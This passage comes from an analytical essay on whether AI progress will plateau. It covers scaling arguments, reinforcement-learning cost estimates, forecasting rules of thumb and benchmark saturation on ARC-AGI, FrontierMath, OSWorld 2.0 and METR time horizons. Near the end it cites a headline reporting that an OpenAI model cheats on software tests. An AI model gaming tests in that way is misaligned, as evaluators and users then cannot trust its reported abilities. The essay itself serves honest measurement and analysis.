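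The shortage of text thus becomes a shortage of reliable ways to score answers. One way round this is to have another model judge them. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis expected this to bring at most a one-off improvement, and thought reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond subjects where answers are easy to verify. Amodei is almost certain that it will. Researchers have got past several expected data limits by finding new ways to generate data, which supports Amodei's view, but this doesn't show how long they can keep doing it.

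### Training that does not transfer

Sutskever's main complaint is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. He found this difficult to explain because the same models did very well on hard tests.

His best guess was that companies wanting impressive scores on release day tend to choose reinforcement learning exercises that resemble the tests. Pretraining doesn't require developers to choose what the model practises, because they use all the text they can get. Sutskever compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, though he thought the models were a more extreme case. He and Patel agreed that another student, who practises for 100 hours and also does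 well, would have the better career.

This is the background to his November 2025 forecast. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said research was now returning, with much bigger computers. He said models with a hundred times the scale would be different "for sure", but he did not believe everything would be transformed. If models generalise badly because of how they learn, a larger model that learns the same way will have the same weakness.

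Ruthenis went further and pictured a model's abilities as small, scattered regions in the space of all problems, each surrounding a problem whose solution appears in the training data. On this view, a model can do one task and fail at a very similar one, even though any person who could do the first could do the second. He expected reinforcement learning to produce tools that work reliably in fixed settings but "fall flat on their faces" outside them. Long projects would be especially hard, because the situation grows more complex until it no longer resembles anything the model has memorised.

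If Amodei is right, models should improve at tasks they never practised as developers add more exercises, and each new skill should need fewer exercises than the last. If Ruthenis is right, developers will need a new set for every skill indefinitely. Sutskever had heard that every company has teams producing new exercises, which fits both accounts, because Amodei thinks generalisation comes from the breadth of training. Outsiders can't tell from test scores who is right unless they know what the models practised.

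### Skills that stay frozen

Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends, so the model learns nothing lasting from its work. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* treats this as decisive. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, which imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the top league. The essay compares it with a human assumed to have played for two-thirds of every day from birth until turning professional at 35. Even on those absurd assumptions, the human needed only 23 years of practice, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster.

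The top league has only about 1,000 players worldwide, and some of them suspect that AlphaStar's win rate stopped rising because the same people kept playing against AlphaStar, which did not adapt, and worked out how to beat it. The essay concludes that having a skill includes being able to adjust it, and that scaling can't substitute for fast learning when a situation has just changed and there is little data about it.

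AlphaStar is a poor stand-in for a language model, however. It learned a single game, while a pretrained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, as GPT-3 did. The figure of 2,500 also leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the human player. A company needs to train a model only once to run millions of copies, so slow learning is less of a handicap for a model than for a person.

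These replies do not solve the memory problem. A model loses what it learned from its context when the context is gone, unless the developers save it somewhere. Amodei thinks a long enough context may be sufficient. Khoja and Hiscott think lasting memory needs a breakthrough, although Khoja gives even odds of a near-perfect score on the ten abilities by the end of 2028. Someone can therefore accept most of the frozen-skills argument and still expect AGI soon. The essay puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand, but its argument can't support that much confidence. By its own account, nobody knows when researchers will solve learning from video, one of the problems it describes as essential.

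### When the next improvement costs too much

In October 2025 Toby Ord worked out how efficiently reinforcement learning turns computing power into better scores. He started from two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The charts showed o1's scores on AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. When o1 used about 100 times as much computing power on each answer, its score rose from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord found the same climb for several other reasoning models and tests, though some combinations level off earlier. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised o1's score only from about 33% to 66%.

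In the middle of the range, Ord's figures amount to a simple rule:

$$\text{points gained} \approx 30\log_{10} I \quad \text{or} \quad 15\log_{10} R$$

- $I$ is the factor by which computing power per answer increases.
- $R$ is the factor by which computing power for reinforcement learning increases.

For equal gains, $R = I^2$, where $R$ is the factor by which reinforcement learning increases and $I$ is the factor by which computing power per answer increases. A threefold increase in computing power per answer gives about the same gain as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and a hundredfold increase gives the same gain as a ten-thousandfold one. OpenAI's next model in the series, o3, fitted the pattern, with scores rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning.

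Reinforcement learning was still a bargain at first, because companies had been doing so little of it. The total bill depends on its size relative to pretraining, which counts as 1 here:

| Reinforcement learning before a tenfold increase | After | Total training before | After | Rise in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
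| 10 | 100 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is nearly free, but the fourth multiplies the total cost of training by about nine. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company already spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind.

Ord then asked how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match one of the jumps between GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, each of which used about 100 times more pretraining than the last. Other researchers had estimated that such a jump is equivalent to using a thousand times more computing power per answer. Squaring this gives a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, that would mean a million data centres the size of the one xAI used, and five years of the world's electricity. He concluded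 that companies would mostly have to let models think for longer instead, which they must pay for with every answer.

The main weakness of his calculation is that it holds the training method fixed. A better method could give a steeper line, and Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient. The slope also comes from one company's charts for one kind of mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the original pair of charts.

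Improvement can also stop for commercial reasons even when engineers could go further. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples. In the 2000s, chip makers stopped raising processor clock speeds because it cost too much and the processor no longer limited computer performance. In the 1970s, aircraft stopped getting faster, mainly because airlines preferred to save fuel. Neither trend showed signs of ending beforehand. In 2024, they saw similar pressure on the size of language models. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much to use as GPT-4 and was about as good or better, and price, rather than capability, was holding back many possible applications.

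So far, customers have been willing to pay for improvement. In the discussion of *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), one participant cited Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had reached $30 billion and was reportedly nearing $45 billion by early May 2026, as a sign that models were becoming more like AGI. A sceptic replied that revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, and that at the same rate it would reach $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, about 24 times today's world output. Growth must therefore slow. The sceptic added that narrow AI can also make a lot of money. Revenue on this scale makes it less likely that scaling will stop early for commercial reasons, but it doesn't show that models are acquiring the abilities they lack.

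### A plateau of one method or of the whole field

Most of these critics predict a limit for language models but don't think AI research as a whole will stop there. Byrnes thinks the most likely route to transformative AI is an algorithm closer to the brain's, and that 10 or 20 years is more than enough time to invent and scale one. Ruthenis expects someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s. Sutskever runs a company that is looking for one.

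In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that even if language models can't become AGI, the delay may be short. For a process that nobody understands, he uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, which says that it will probably last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses,

$$P(\text{change within } x \text{ years}) = \frac{x}{a + x}$$

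where $a$ is the number of years since the last change. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, dates from 2017, so $a$ was 9. This gives a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years and an even chance within nine. For something as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years.

The result depends on which past invention the missing one resembles. If AGI needs an idea as basic as the neural network, which Alexander dates to the 1950s, $a$ is about 70 and the 25% point is more than 20 years away. The formula also estimates when an invention as important as the transformer will arrive, and that invention might still not be the one AGI needs.

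Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on the formula. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a new method could start on the enormous computers that already exist. Companies have little reason to risk switching methods while language models keep improving. If progress stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the alternatives they already knew about, after which scaling would continue from where it left off.

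His own history of the airspeed record, from another post, shows how this could fail. For several generations, a new type of engine took over when the previous one reached its limit. Then ramjets topped out at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, nobody wanted to pay for a successor, and the record has stood since. A whole field can stall this way when its current method reaches its limit and no replacement is worth paying for. That seems unlikely for AI while companies are competing to build it, but it could happen if a plateau lasted long enough to drive investors away.

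### Guessing where the curve bends

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander accepts the common claim that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. But he points out that forecasters tend to predict the levelling off too early. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten, and energy forecasters made the same mistake about the growth of solar power.

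The mathematics helps to explain why. A standard sigmoid has the formula

$$y = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ sets the speed of growth, and $t_0$ is the midpoint, when growth begins to slow. Long before the midpoint, this is almost exactly $L e^{k(t - t_0)}$, an ordinary exponential. A ceiling twice as high with a slightly later midpoint gives the same early curve, so early data can't show how high the ceiling is.

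*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) tried to estimate when progress would slow anyway. Using METR's estimates of models' time horizons at a 50% success rate, the paper fitted one sigmoid to the abilities of base models and another to the gains from reasoning. The first reached its midpoint just after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The second would reach its midpoint soon, so the paper predicted a plateau "in the near future". Alexander puts this forecast first in his list of mistaken sigmoids because the next model released beat the predicted curve.

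One new model is limited evidence, and the measurements are disputed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data with different statistical models and proposes new estimates, so a model's exact position on the graph depends partly on the method. The forecast's failure is evidence against a plateau in early 2026, but it has little bearing on whether one will occur in 2028.

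Without a good account of what drives the trend, Alexander would again use Lindy's Law. He dates the scaling era from 2019, so $a$ is 7, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. A critic in the discussion of *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* objected that comedians at a New York delicatessen came up with the law to guess how long shows would run, and that it fails for share prices. The law also misleads when a limit is already visible, since a driver who has covered 100 metres should not expect to cover another 100 with a wall 10 metres ahead.

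Alexander recommends the law only to people who can't identify a limit to progress, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can. Ord's calculation is the best candidate for such a limit because it gives a cause and a rough estimate of what further progress would require. The arguments about transfer and frozen skills also offer possible causes, but no estimate of when progress will stop.

### Stalling at broad human competence

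A plateau could also come very late. Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025), in *A Medium Scenario*, imagine models that become reliable and can handle long projects but are hard to make smarter. In their scenario, a company releases an AI worker in spring 2027 that can do most office jobs. About 4% of people are still smarter than the best models, and this doesn't look likely to change soon. AI research and other frontier fields are hard to automate, but young people can hardly find office work because most jobs don't need that much intelligence.

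Lenthall-Cleary thinks such a stall is plausible but far from certain. It would happen if very high intelligence needed far more computing power than anyone could supply, and other methods would probably then run into the same limit. Once models could do most jobs, there would also be less commercial pressure to make them smarter, although AI research itself would remain a strong reason to try. The history of games is evidence against a stall, since chess and Go programs passed the best humans without stalling just below them. But each of those programs had one clear objective and an automatic way to score it.

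The scenario is awkward for the saturation definition. Morris and colleagues would count these systems as AGI because they match most adults at most cognitive tasks. The saturation definition would exclude them, even after they had taken over most office jobs, because they couldn't do the work of the best scientists.

### How the forecasts have fared

Several of these writers made forecasts in 2025 that later events can test:

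| Who | Forecast | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ruthenis, March | FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, would probably fall by the end of 2025 | Too early for the hardest tier, which Epoch AI added in July 2025 and declared saturated in September 2026 |
| Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues, June | A model would pass 50% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 in November | Nearly right |
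| Ord, October | Reinforcement learning had perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase left | Unknown, because companies keep the figures confidential |
| Sutskever, November | A hundredfold increase in scale would help without transforming everything | Not tested |
| *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, November | Even a millionfold increase might not give language models their first correct new idea | Failed |

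A reader of *A Medium Scenario* supplied the actual ARC-AGI-2 result, 45% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The claim about new ideas proved wrong in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check step by step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. But answers are easiest to verify in mathematics, so this success does not refute Ruthenis's narrower claim about other subjects. He had made an exception for mathematics himself, writing that his other predictions might no longer hold if models solved it.

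Ruthenis's forecast about GPT-5 is harder to judge. He expected it to improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. He was predicting the effect of much more pretraining, but he also noted that OpenAI apparently planned to give the name GPT-5 to a combination of its existing products. GPT-5's score on the ten abilities, more than twice GPT-4's, is therefore weak evidence of whether more pretraining had stopped producing useful gains.

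In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor thought scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or might already be over. Allowing for the second possibility was too pessimistic, unless "scaling" means pretraining alone. By October 2025, Ord thought that pretraining had stalled but that reinforcement learning and longer thinking had kept the scaling era going.

Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. He reported that agents were still unreliable and that no system had done more than four of the ten tasks he had set with Brundage. He also wrote that faith in scaling as a route to AGI had dissipated, and predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. But according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts suddenly began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence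 explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The same article says AI has become a little more useful every month for years, through both changes of mood.

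## What saturated tests show about covering all tasks

Most of what people know about AI progress comes from tests, and a test covers only the tasks its makers chose. Critics can therefore accept every record score of 2025 and 2026 and still think models are improving only at what people measure. If they are right, models could get top scores on every existing test and still be unable to do a lot of ordinary work.

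### Chollet's practical criterion

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, but he has also suggested a simpler way to recognise AGI. He and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which runs tests and competitions for AI systems. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

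Chollet defines AGI by the saturation of tests. His definition is met when people run out of tasks that expose a gap, whereas the scaling version is met when building larger models stops bringing improvement. His version avoids one of the worst problems with "every cognitive task", because nobody has to list the tasks in advance. A single easy task that AI fails is enough to show that AGI has not arrived. The criterion is also less demanding, since tasks that only experts can do don't count, so a system could meet it while larger models kept getting better at designing drugs.

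It is hard to confirm that such tasks are impossible to create, because designers who find no gap may have looked in the wrong place. People also have to decide what "easy" means and who counts as a regular human, and ARC Prize has defined both fairly generously in its tests.

### From 3% to 95% on coloured grids

Chollet published the first test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A simple rule might be that objects fall down. Every puzzle has its own rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge, so memorising answers shouldn't help.

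The language model GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, although developers had by then scaled up their base models more than 10,000-fold. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public puzzles, but Chollet still considered it a breakthrough. He thought GPT-4 could not have matched the result with any amount of extra computing power.

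ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, and its puzzles often combine several rules. In one puzzle, the test-taker has to cut out a framed area, resize the shapes around it and fit each one into the matching hole. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reported that the released version of o3 scored 53.0% on the first test and 3.0% on the second. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

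The 100% score often attributed to people is true only of groups. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 members of the public and kept a puzzle if at least two of them had solved it. According to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, the average person scored 66%, while five to ten people together had all the right answers. A model therefore overtakes the average person once it scores above 66%, well below the maximum of 100%.

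Some of the rise may come from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on enormous numbers of ARC-like tasks. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent such practice if developers can generate millions of similar ones.

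### The flat line of April 2025

In April 2025 a sceptic in an online discussion argued that AI progress was slow because a chart of GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 would be almost flat, listing 0.0% for every model from GPT-2 to GPT-4.5. Others replied that the designers had chosen tasks that models failed, and that scores might jump within a generation or two. Scores did jump in that time, so the flat line is no longer evidence that AI cannot do these puzzles.

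It was weak evidence even then, because the test was too hard to show differences between the models. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as mostly noise. Systems that scored between 0.9% and 3.0% on this test ranged from 17% to 56% on the older ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize said in 2025 that the older test was more sensitive for the models of that time.

Two parts of the sceptic's argument hold up. First, even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2 would not show that a system is an AGI, because the test is a kind of puzzle game, and ARC Prize agrees. Second, scores did stay flat for models that only predicted text. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest base models, without any reasoning step, still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026. Scaling can be credited with the gains only if it includes the computing power that models use while they answer and the training that taught them to use it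 well.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few keys to press. Nobody explains the rules or even the aim, so the player has to explore, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. ARC Prize made its private games different from the public examples so that practising on the examples would help less.

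Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. This shows that people can collectively solve every game, but a game that eight out of ten people failed to finish could still qualify as easy for humans.

A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $h$ is a typical number of actions for people who finished the level, and $a$ is the number the model took. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the bonus for unusually short solutions. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the introductory level contributes a fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished only that level of every such game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7%.

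When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A few weeks later, ddxgz reported in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, though both had improved on many other tests. In July, ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16%. In September, it reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

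The two scores come from different harnesses. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The other harness uses OpenAI's context management, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With OpenAI's context management, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

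ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms, and with it the test is not saturated, though OpenAI says it is. OpenAI's harness seems reasonable for judging what Astra can do, because the human players could also remember their thinking from the previous move. It also differs from a harness built for particular games. One of those raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

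Astra also learned the games efficiently, using fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels with OpenAI's harness. ARC Prize had wrongly expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* had argued that reasoning models could automate a subject only if they already knew a lot about it and had an exact way to check their answers. Astra's result counts against the first condition, since the games were new and needed very little knowledge. It doesn't count against the second, because a game shows clearly when the player has won. Outsiders also can't check how many similar games OpenAI used in training.

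ARC Prize called the result a milestone but did not call Astra an AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a top score would not be proof of AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Few people would find either easy, so failing at them would not count against a system under Chollet's criterion. Running out of tasks that people find easy and AI fails would suggest the criterion was close to being met, but ARC Prize has not given this as its reason for considering new tests.

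### Mathematics that takes experts days

FrontierMath Tier 4 is at the opposite extreme, because hardly anyone can solve its problems. The hardest can take a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several days. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, and GPT-5 Pro reached 13% later that year. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported a score of 97.6% for Astra, which matches solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

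These scores come from more than one version of the problem set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a major revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed another seven. If all 19 faults had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. The real effect was probably smaller, because some faults would not have changed the result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that several models had been giving the right answer to one misprinted public problem as it was printed. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same, with Claude Fable 5 at 88%.

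OpenAI also has a possible conflict of interest, because it paid for FrontierMath and can see some of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the number as 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI could not see, so it did better on those than on the ones OpenAI could see. Astra missed at most one problem, so it must also have solved nearly all the hidden ones.

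A model must submit each answer as a short program that returns a number or a formula. This format makes marking reliable, but it leaves out much of what mathematicians do, including deciding which questions are worth asking. The score shows that models can now solve very hard problems with definite answers, but with only one mark left to gain, the test can't measure whether a larger model would be a better mathematician.

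### A morning's work at a computer

OSWorld tests how well a model operates a real computer by looking at the screen and using a mouse, a keyboard and other tools. The best models complete about 80% of the tasks in the first version, which typically take a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 longer tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed only 20.6% of them.

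In one task, the model has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guide, works out the right amount from messy receipts, checks it against emails and bank records, and finds an employee's details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. Some of the evidence is inconsistent, so it also has to ask the user. Models could mostly handle the software, but they forgot instructions, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and did not check their work. They also finished longer tasks less often. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take longer than 163 minutes.

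Tasks average about 27 checkpoints each, and the test has two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks in which a model passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Suppose one model does half the tasks perfectly and fails the rest completely, while another gets halfway through every task. Both have a partial score of 50%, but their full completion scores are 50% and 0%.

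OpenAI's launch figure for Astra, 72.6%, is a partial score, so it cannot be compared with the 20.6%. It can be compared with Opus 4.8's 54.8%, but only roughly, because OpenAI used a later version of the test and only some of its tasks. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, listed these scores in late November 2026. Snorkel AI, which measured one of them, helped create the benchmark.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who measured it |
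|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | The benchmark's creators |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's creators |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular AI |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

Simular's agent has a higher partial score than Meta's model but finishes fewer tasks, so neither measure determines the other. Models improved a lot on both measures within five months, but they still fail to finish most of the tasks.

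Under Chollet's criterion, one easy task that AI fails would be enough to show that AGI has not been reached. The test's many expense claims may be easy enough to count, but some of the other tasks need specialist software that most people have never used, and full completion is a strict standard. Someone with an independent 97% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints would fully complete only 44% of such tasks. The creators had two people work through every task, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how often an ordinary office worker would complete them without mistakes. The criterion was probably still unmet in late 2026, but testing it properly would require scores from ordinary people on the same tasks.

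### Do the gains go beyond the tests?

None of these tests is a fair sample of human work. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version of ARC is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". OSWorld 2.0 likewise uses workflows with features that earlier tests neglected, such as information that changes halfway through. When designers select tasks this way, the first scores will be low however capable the models are, so a low score doesn't show how much human work models still can't do.

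The later rise is ambiguous too, because developers can practise for a well-known test, as Sutskever suspected they do. Researchers could test how much this matters by drawing tasks at random from the work people actually do, without first checking which ones models fail, and keeping them secret. If scores on these tasks rose about as fast as scores on public tests, the gains would be broad. If they rose much more slowly, the critics would be right about measurement.

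The results so far suggest an answer between the two extremes. Astra's success at games it had not seen is hard to explain as memorisation, and models have improved at coloured grids, advanced mathematics and office work over the same period. But all the nearly perfect scores are on tasks with fixed rules or a definite answer. Scores are much lower on long tasks where the model has to notice for itself that something has changed.

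### How to read a flat curve

Sooner or later, the scores on any test stop rising. There are at least five possible reasons, and each should leave different evidence.

| Why scores stopped rising | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The test has no room left | Scores are close to the maximum, and a harder version of the same tasks separates the models again |
| Some questions are faulty | Experts go through the questions that the best models miss and find mistakes in the wording or the marking |
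| Developers stopped spending | Scores are flat when plotted against the date but still rise when plotted against computing power |
| The models have reached a limit | Scores stay well below the maximum on sound questions, although developers keep adding computing power |
| The work is finished | Larger models do no better even on new tasks that users bring, and users find nothing left to improve |

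It makes sense to check the test before drawing conclusions about the models. OSWorld's short tasks left little room for higher scores, but the longer version immediately showed how much computer work the models couldn't do. A test can also saturate for only some systems or tasks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) says that AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, has reached a "saturation point" for specialised agents on simple tasks within one app. A test can also be too hard, as ARC-AGI-2 was in early 2025, and then an easier version is more useful. The second check matters because, as with FrontierMath, some of the missing points can be due to problems with the test.

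If the test is sound, the next thing to check is computing power, because scores can also flatten when developers stop spending on it. If developers have scaled up a hundredfold and gained nothing, the models have probably reached a limit, though it may be a limit of one method. Base models stayed near zero on ARC-AGI-1 through a ten-thousandfold increase in scale, and scores rose once developers trained models to reason.

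GPT-5.5's flat curve on OSWorld 2.0 is easy to misread. The model completed about 13% to 14% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. The first two explanations don't fit, because the test left plenty of room for higher scores and other models did better on the same questions. GPT-5.5 used only about 95 steps per task on average, so raising the limit from 150 to 500 would rarely have made any difference. The curve is flat mostly because GPT-5.5 stopped early, so it doesn't show that extra effort is useless to the model. Stopping early is a weakness of one model, and it gives no reason to think that language models in general can't use more steps.

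Of the five explanations, only finished work would support a claim of AGI under the saturation definition. No single test can show that the work is finished, because users keep bringing tasks that are not on the test. Researchers would have to search repeatedly for tasks on which a larger model does better and find none.

### An index that has not flattened

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, so it can continue to rise after individual tests saturate. Epoch estimates an ability $C$ for each model and a difficulty $D$ for each test, choosing values that best fit this curve:

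$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

The slope $\alpha$ sets how sharply scores on a test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If harder tests are added to the index as the old ones saturate, a stronger model can still get a higher ability estimate. The scale has no maximum, and its points are not percentages.

On this scale, the best model's score rose from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the recent rate at about 15 points a year, nearly twice the rate before April 2024. Epoch later estimated 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year. These rates depend on the dates and models chosen, but they suggest a roughly steady pace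 over the past two years.

So the curve had not flattened by September 2026, which is evidence against a general plateau up to then, though not against one later. Later models did noticeably better than GPT-5, so GPT-5 was not a saturated model. The index can't show how much of the improvement came from scaling and how much from better methods. It also covers only what people chose to measure, so it could rise for years while models made no progress on other work.

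If the index levels off, researchers will first need to check whether it still contains enough difficult tests. On a test of 41 questions, a model with a true success rate of 97.6% should miss one on average, and a model with a rate of 99% should miss about 0.4. Nobody could reliably tell the two models apart from a single attempt. FrontierMath Tier 4 therefore adds little information about the strongest models to the index, and Epoch will need tests as hard for future models as OSWorld 2.0 was for those of June 2026. A flat index that included such tests would be much stronger evidence that progress had stopped, and researchers could then compare it with the growth in computing power to find out why.

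## Whether models are fast, reliable and cheap enough

A record score shows what a model can achieve with as much time and money as the testers allow. Someone handing over a job also needs to know how often the model will succeed, how long it will take and what the finished work will cost. Compared with the person who would otherwise do the job, models do best on speed and worst on reliability. Users can often improve one of the three by sacrificing another. Checking a model's work, for example, catches errors but takes time and money, so a model that looks fast or cheap may be neither once the checking is included.

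### How METR measures reliability

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It calculates one as follows:

1. Skilled professionals do a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time they typically need is the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
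2. A model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and tokens.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are for people. The model itself may finish in minutes.

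| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | At most 0.19 |

The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from METR's original set of tasks. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) copied the GPT-5 figures from METR's report. In early 2026, METR tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1. The change of tasks matters less than the differences between the models. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set, most results stayed within the old margins of error, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 moved to 5 h 20 min.

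From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes. Anyone who needed work done correctly four times out of five would have gained little from the new model. Mythos Preview then raised the 80% horizon about sevenfold, so reliability improved, but later and less evenly than the 50% horizon.

All of these numbers are imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The main problem is that the test has too few long tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and that METR considers any estimate above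 that length unreliable.

### From half the time to 99 times in 100

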